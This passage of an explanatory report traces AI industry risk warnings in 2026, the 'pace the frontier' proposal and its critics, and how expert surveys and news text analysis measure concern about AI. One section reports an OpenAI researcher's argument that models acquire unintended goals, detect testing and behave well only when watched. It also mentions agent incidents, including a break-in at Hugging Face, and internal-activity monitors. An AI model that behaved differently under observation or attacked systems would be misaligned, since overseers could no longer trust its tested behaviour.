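Some of these statements changed as people repeated them. Hubinger's "within the next decade" most naturally means by about 2036, but paddo summarised it as "this decade", which would leave a little over four years. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarised Hubinger as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet, but Hubinger was talking about superintelligence, not the models Anthropic was already selling.

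The replies show that people at several companies, including some in senior safety jobs, were seriously concerned. It is unclear from the replies how many employees felt the same, because those who thought Coxon was wrong had good reason to stay out of the argument. Constantin reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he was right, junior staff were not exaggerating what their managers thought. But this is one employee's impression, and an anonymous survey inside the companies would be a better test.

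paddo quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The two men seem to have differed mainly over what to do. Coxon left, while Amodei proposed to continue building AI more slowly.

### 12 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and three other AI company leaders responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds rival models, quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that its details needed work.

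Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that in nine hours the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds to endorse slower development. He called Musk's support a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide appeals. But Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, so he was returning to an earlier position. Berkowitz also reported that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was a major customer of Musk's data centres.

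The plan they endorsed has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He also argued that if democracies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects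 would overtake them.

The endorsements were public, but they were short and bound no one. None of the three replies gave a speed, a date or a sum of money. Competing companies that agree to limit their progress may also be breaking the law unless they have government permission, because competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

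### Would slowing down help?

Two days later Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on AI for over fifteen years, welcomed the leaders' proposals in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* but said they overlooked a serious problem. He argued that models understand their circumstances so well that people are losing the ability to test how the models behave when nobody is watching.

Selsam argued that training gives models goals nobody intended, and that they sometimes do extreme things to achieve them. A model able to overpower humanity would also have many new and undesirable ways of achieving those goals, so he argued that people should not expect it to keep behaving well once it realised they could no longer restrain it. He guessed that a system shaped by hard engineering problems might pursue runaway industrialisation until the planet became uninhabitable for people.

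He cited the same incidents as Amodei as evidence. He accepted that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks, but he was troubled that even someone who knew about every mistake would not have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for the group. Developers could correct the rewards that led to this behaviour and still not know what else their training had produced.

Selsam's statement challenges the main reason for pacing. Amodei wanted time to experiment on models, which he considered a "gold mine" of insight. Selsam expected future experiments to reveal almost nothing new about how models behave when unrestrained, because the models would recognise that they were being tested and behave well. If he is right, slower development would produce more reassuring test results but would not make people much safer.

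The weakness of this argument is that a model's misbehaviour confirms the danger, but its good behaviour can never count against it, because the model may have detected that people are watching. Evidence from a model's internal activity could help, and Pachocki hoped to train monitors that read this activity directly instead of relying on what the model writes or does. Whether extra time would be useful depends largely on whether such methods work on models that have information about them.

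The same day, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on alignment. He believed that AI "has the potential to kill us all", according to Wright (2026) in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic was the first company to act on outside evaluation. On 15 October it began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, access similar to that of an employee, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wanted evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

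METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check most of the grounds for those conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible safety reason, but a company with trade secrets would also want such details removed.

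OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

There is less evidence that companies have slowed down. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but released the model on 3 September. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that the delay was at least six weeks, from November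 to January, to allow time for security improvements.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Marketing, regulation or fear

Critics have suggested several self-interested motives for these warnings. One is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Another is regulatory capture. Testing and audits cost a rich company relatively little, so strict rules may protect it from smaller rivals.

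David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He suspected regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz suggested the motive was more defensive, since embracing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

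Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that sincerity is not enough. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and that Amodei was not "worried enough to delay going public". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public on 19 November.

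Karpf was particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and argued that if they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to act as a check on Enron. The redactions in METR's report a few weeks later gave his worry some support, though METR was free to disclose that they existed.

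Company staff mostly responded to the accusation that their warnings were marketing. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies of recklessness, which was unlikely to raise the share price of either. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". His promise is much weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because nobody can hold him to it.

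What some leaders said and did earlier also suggests that marketing doesn't fully explain their warnings. Altman called AI a threat to humanity's existence before he had an AI company, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016. Warnings can also be bad for business. Coxon's resignation helped provoke public and congressional outrage as Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares.

None of this rebuts Karpf's argument, because a frightened executive can still prefer rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* made a similar point about an earlier Anthropic proposal, which called for slowing AI development when the company was one of the leaders. Amodei's June proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt small developers but not a rival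 that released a very large open model.

The speakers may believe their warnings, and the remedies they propose may serve their companies. These are separate questions that need different evidence. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board that September, he asked the public to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

| Fact to look for | What it would help to settle | Evidence by early December 2026 |
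|---|---|---|
| Private risk estimates written before the public warnings | Whether the fear is real | Staff describe such fears; no company has published internal estimates |
| Warnings that continue after they stop being useful | Whether the fear is real | Amodei repeated his after Anthropic had sold its shares |
| A delay that costs a company its lead | Whether the fear outweighs profit | Anthropic postponed one training run by at least six weeks |
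| Support for rules that would hurt the company | Whether the remedies are self-serving | Amodei would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's |
| Evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings | Whether the companies accept real oversight | METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence |

So far, the evidence that AI company leaders and staff believe their warnings is stronger than the evidence that the regulation they propose isn't self-serving. Coxon gave up money, and the warnings have come from too many people with different interests for advertising to explain them all. A power to block models would bind Anthropic, but the company also wants the government to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back its foreign competitors. Lobbying records would show whether Anthropic still supports a rule once legislators change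 it in a way that costs the company money.

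## Surveys and forecasts

The scientists, executives and employees who warned publicly about AI chose to speak, while colleagues who disagreed could stay silent. Surveys can reach some of those colleagues, so they are the best available test of whether the average expert became more pessimistic or mainly the public voices did. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

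### Expected risk before the hopeful letter of 2015

Some computer scientists took the danger seriously half a century ago. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American researchers, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

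At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 100 of the 123 people who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. That view is consistent with the calm tone of the AAAI panel in 2009.

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 13% to a bad outcome and 18% to an extremely bad one, a total of 31%.

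| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 60% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 52% | 13% | 18% |

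The 31% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. People from the AGI conferences, which the two men had hosted, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the highest estimates of existential catastrophe. The Greek researchers gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of only 19%, and the most-cited authors gave them 21%.

The most-cited authors put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8% on average, less than two years before the Future of Life Institute's upbeat research letter. The letter's tone is therefore not evidence that leading researchers thought the danger was negligible.

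The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results would be too high. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three. They found no sign that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule this out, and the comparison covered only dates, not risks.

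### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a much larger survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). In 2022, 738 researchers from two conferences took part, 17% of those invited. The 2023 survey covered six venues, and 2,778 researchers (15%) took part.

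Their main question about risk closely follows Müller and Bostrom's, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. But they set a higher standard for high-level machine intelligence, requiring machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
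| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome from AI halved, while the median for an extremely bad outcome did not change. Over the same period, many more researchers came to want safety research to have priority.

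The release of ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Public warnings became much darker over that period, but the average survey answer became slightly less pessimistic. The mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

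Researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner but did not raise their estimate of catastrophe. The wording of the question explains much of this. Respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and then judge the long run, so the date hardly affects their answers. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance of catastrophe once human-level AI exists, and a 30% chance that it will exist by 2047. Her estimate of a catastrophe from AI built by then is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. If she raises the 30% to 50%, that estimate becomes 2.5%, but her answer to the survey is still 5%. Researchers can therefore feel more urgency even if the median answer stays the same.

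Other researchers got different results in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes how they resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. That group's joint forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The main sample, 524 authors from the same two conferences, gave a median probability of only 2% to an extremely bad outcome, according to Grace and colleagues. So expert opinion did not move steadily towards alarm even before ChatGPT.

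The results of the 2024 wave could show whether the estimates rose after the warnings of 2023. Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods that she wrote after a journal published the 2023 paper in October 2025.

### How one survey produces several headlines

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 randomly chosen respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

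The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.1%, because the two highest answers add up to 115 of the 161 points. If those two researchers lowered their answers to 10%, the mean would drop to 6.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

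The real answers were similarly uneven, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models. Their answers clustered far more closely, around 10%, probably because they reflected what people had written.

A journalist could therefore write any of these headlines about the 2023 survey, and all would be accurate:

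- AI researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% (the median);
- AI researchers put the risk at 16% (the mean);
- nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk (47% did);
- most AI researchers expect good outcomes to be likelier than bad ones (68% did).

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, because a few extreme answers cannot move it far. But it can miss a real change. If a minority of respondents above the median raised their answers from 20% one year to 60% the next, the median would stay the same. The mean would rise, but it would not show that only a minority had become more worried.

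### Response rates, wording and sponsorship

Of the researchers invited, 15% responded, and the rest may think differently. Grace replies that such rates are normal for large surveys. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team paid respondents $50, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey.

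She also checked whether worried people had pushed the result up. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little also gave a median chance of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

This is good evidence against AI safety enthusiasts having produced the result, but weaker evidence against a boycott by sceptics like Dreyfus. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks the share is unlikely to be that high. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have answered 0% while the other non-respondents would have answered like the participants, the true median would be roughly the participants' 45th percentile. In 2023 that was 5%, the same as the participants' median, while the mean would fall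 from 16.2% to about 14.8%. Only a much bigger boycott would bring the median close to zero.

The wording has drawn sharper criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. The objection is fair for the question about long-run outcomes, but the question about extinction or disempowerment does not require that assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

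Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace and colleagues did ask one group a more specific question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. That group's median answer was higher, at 10%. This is illogical, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The two versions went to different people, chosen at random, so the added detail probably made the danger easier to imagine.

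Wording affected the dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when AI would be able to do every task, and others when it would be able to do every occupation. These are nearly the same achievement, yet the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, so the data don't support calling the figure a "5% chance of extinction".

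The last complaint is about the surveys' funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also had support from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that this kind of research is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. The questions and anonymised answers are public, which makes crude manipulation unlikely, but funders can still influence which questions get a large survey. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose members might have given different answers.

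### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which reduces the composition effect by questioning the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts come from several fields, not only AI research. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

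Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

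| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a major catastrophe would occur, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

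The next wave ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered benefits. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. The same panel expected rapid progress to bring both the greatest benefits and the greatest danger, so an accurate account of its forecasts could sound hopeful or alarmed depending on which ones it included.

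Specialists in existential risk gave much higher estimates. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, surveyed attendees in February. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest estimate was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023.

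People who think the risk is tiny rarely devote their careers to it, which probably explains much of the gap. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated essays by prominent members of the group. The organisers accepted part of this but thought many respondents had formed their opinions earlier.

### Why the results do not form one trend line

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Result |
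|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 researchers and conference participants | Existential catastrophe, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Long run | Mean 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | Extremely bad, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Long run | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
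| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 specialists in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts from several fields | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Joining the first figure in each row, using the rapid scenario for 2026, would give 18%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 10%. Experts' concern would appear to fall, rise sharply and fall again within months, even if nobody had changed their mind, because the line would mix means with medians, and AI researchers with specialists in extinction risk.

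Survey results can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard book discussion answered almost the same question as the 1,321 AI researchers. The audience's median before the event was 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The slight difference in wording and the more than two years between the surveys are unlikely to explain that gap.

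Definitions of catastrophe differ just as widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which participants read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for each of 18 kinds of risk, with the highest figure, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's experts gave only 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. But LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The attack on the internet that Amodei feared in September 2026 would meet their definition but fall far short of LEAP's.

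In an early wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario happening. It corrected the report after readers objected, as the comments on *Introducing LEAP* show.

### The average expert and the public voices

The closest comparison across the decade is between the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Both groups assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The mean probability given to the worst outcome was 8% in 2013 and 9% in 2023. The 2013 figure comes from only 29 people, and the definitions differ, but there is no sign of the shift from hope to extinction warnings seen in the open letters.

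A University College London survey is further evidence that the public voices were not typical. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024. The team thought that "a few powerful voices" dominated public debate and tended to stress extreme promises and threats. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

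Grace considers that survey weaker than hers because only 4% of the people invited took part. She is not a neutral judge, since her own survey is a rival, but the low response rate is a real weakness. The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is very high for such an outcome, and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other danger on the list.

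Researchers also disagreed in 2023 about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The pause letter published that spring therefore poorly represented the field's average opinion.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same LEAP panel in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale does not measure whether the change is good or bad. In the later wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

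Moderate forecasts can still be wrong. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, yet by November 2026 Paul Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems. LEAP's experts also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. These errors are a reason to distrust the experts' dates, but less of a reason to distrust their views on risk, because researchers can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

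Most of this evidence predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and no repeated survey has yet published results from after the warnings that September. One newer survey suggests a shift. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the increase could be smaller or larger than it looks. LEAP could best test for a shift by repeating its questions about catastrophe, because its panellists first answered them only three months before the September warnings.

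## Text analysis of news, company writing and social media

Surveys record researchers' answers to questions, while text analysis uses what people have already published. This means nobody can decline to take part, and a computer can compare thousands of articles across decades. But text analysis measures public language, which may differ from what people believe. A newspaper can print more frightening stories while the scientists it covers stay calm, and a company can mention safety more often without being more worried.

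Hope and fear about AI both rose in The New York Times between 1986 and 2016. After ChatGPT's release, some coverage became more negative, but little of it was about extinction.

### Three ways to score tone

In human coding, people read each passage and answer fixed questions about it, such as whether it is optimistic about AI. Readers understand context, but they are slow, cost money and disagree with one another.

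Sentiment scores are faster. A program calculates what share of a text's words appear on a list of positive words and what share appear on a list of negative ones. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) used such a program. The program's lists can include word stems, so "threat*" also matches "threatens" and "threatening".

A topic model groups words that appear in similar contexts, and a researcher then names each group. Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans built one from Twitter posts for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. The group they named "Existential Risk" contains "destroy" and "wipe_out" but also "utopia". A topic model can therefore show that people are discussing AI's ultimate effects more often, but not whether they expect those effects to be good or bad.

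### Scoring the letters of 2015 and 2023

Sentiment scores can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a program adds a point for each positive word, subtracts a point for each negative word, and divides the total by the length of the phrase. Its positive list includes "benefits", "confident" and "positive", and its negative list includes "risk", "disease" and "poverty".

| Phrase | Letter | Words counted | Score |
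|---|---|---|---|
| "The potential benefits are huge" | Research letter, 2015 | "benefits" | 1 ÷ 5 = +20% |
| "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" | Pause letter, 2023 | "confident", "positive" | 2 ÷ 11 = +18% |

The two phrases get almost the same score, but the second is a warning. It comes from a sentence that sets a condition for building powerful AI systems. The signatories asked for a pause because they thought developers had not met this condition. The program does not account for "only once", so it scores the condition as positive.

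The 2015 phrase is hopeful about what AI might achieve, but it doesn't count as reassurance because it leaves open how likely a disaster is. Hawking and his co-authors had also called the benefits "huge" in their much darker 2014 article.

The program can also make the opposite mistake and score hopeful language as negative. It would subtract two points from the 2015 letter for raising the hope of eradicating disease and poverty.

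Errors in scoring words as positive or negative might not cancel out over thousands of articles, as random errors largely would, because the way people write about AI has changed. If more writers demand "safe" and "trustworthy" AI because they are worried, a program that counts those words as positive will wrongly rate their writing as more positive.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 AAAI panel, later measured how the press covered AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) argued that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism, so they paid people to rate the text. They took over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Three online workers scored each paragraph's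 attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale and marked any specific hopes or concerns. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, as the newspaper began to write far more about AI. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Hopes for healthcare and fears about jobs also grew. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988.

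The tripling is based on few passages, since the workers marked loss of control only 231 times across thirty years of coverage. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that about one in five marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed these false alarms but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

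They also trained a program on the marked paragraphs and applied it to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of loss of control followed a similar trend. The rise is therefore less likely to have been limited to one newspaper, although the program was trained on the same workers' judgements and could repeat their mistakes.

Fast and Horvitz cite the newspaper's 2009 article on Horvitz's own panel as one example of the growing fear. The article was much darker than the panel's report, so some of the fear they measured came from journalists rather than from the scientists those journalists covered.

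### The news after ChatGPT

In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues published an analysis of AI news in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Hertie School, the university of one of the five, reported in *Anita Gohdes* (2024) that they found a surge of AI articles in 2023, driven mostly by generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Of the articles on generative AI, 46% were negative, and positive coverage had declined.

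Gilardi and his colleagues also identified four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, effective accelerationism, and "balanced risks", which calls for governing present and existential dangers together. Articles about deepfakes and articles about extinction can both count as negative, so we cannot tell from the 46% which narrative made the coverage negative. Other research suggests that extinction contributed little. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks made up only 3.5% of the harms counted in news coverage, and societal risks 31.1%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found an emphasis on social, economic and environmental risks, though it was weaker in Israeli and Indian outlets than in American and British ones.

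Swedish articles followed a similar pattern. Researchers read the articles for *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) and sorted them by the kind of risk they described. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased modestly. One article about long-term risks accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

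Paluch analyzed 14,752 articles published by 14 American outlets from 2018 to 2024 and found that two measures of them moved in opposite directions. The articles' emotional tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, but hopeful words about the future gained on fearful ones by 0.026 standard deviations a year. A standard deviation measures how much the articles typically differ from one another. Paluch suggested that journalists had become more cautious about AI in the present while presenting its future more as an opportunity.

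Both changes were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. Across all the outlets, he found no significant change in the trend of either measure in the month after ChatGPT's release. But he searched only for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so he would have missed articles that mentioned ChatGPT without that phrase. This may be one reason his results look milder than the 46% that Gilardi and his colleagues reported for generative AI.

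A negative article about AI may also reflect the newspaper's general tone. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested this with 8,924 AI articles and 4,000 articles on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations. They used two AI language models to judge each article's sentiment and state its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it.

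In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of other articles. In China, India and the Middle East, only 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative. North American AI articles were also more likely to have a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap shrank to 5 points.

They concluded that the caution came largely from a general habit of negative reporting. The comparison with other subjects supports this conclusion well. Adjusting for negativity provides weaker evidence because warnings about AI almost always sound negative, so the adjustment could also remove some real concern about AI.

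### AI professionals before and after ChatGPT

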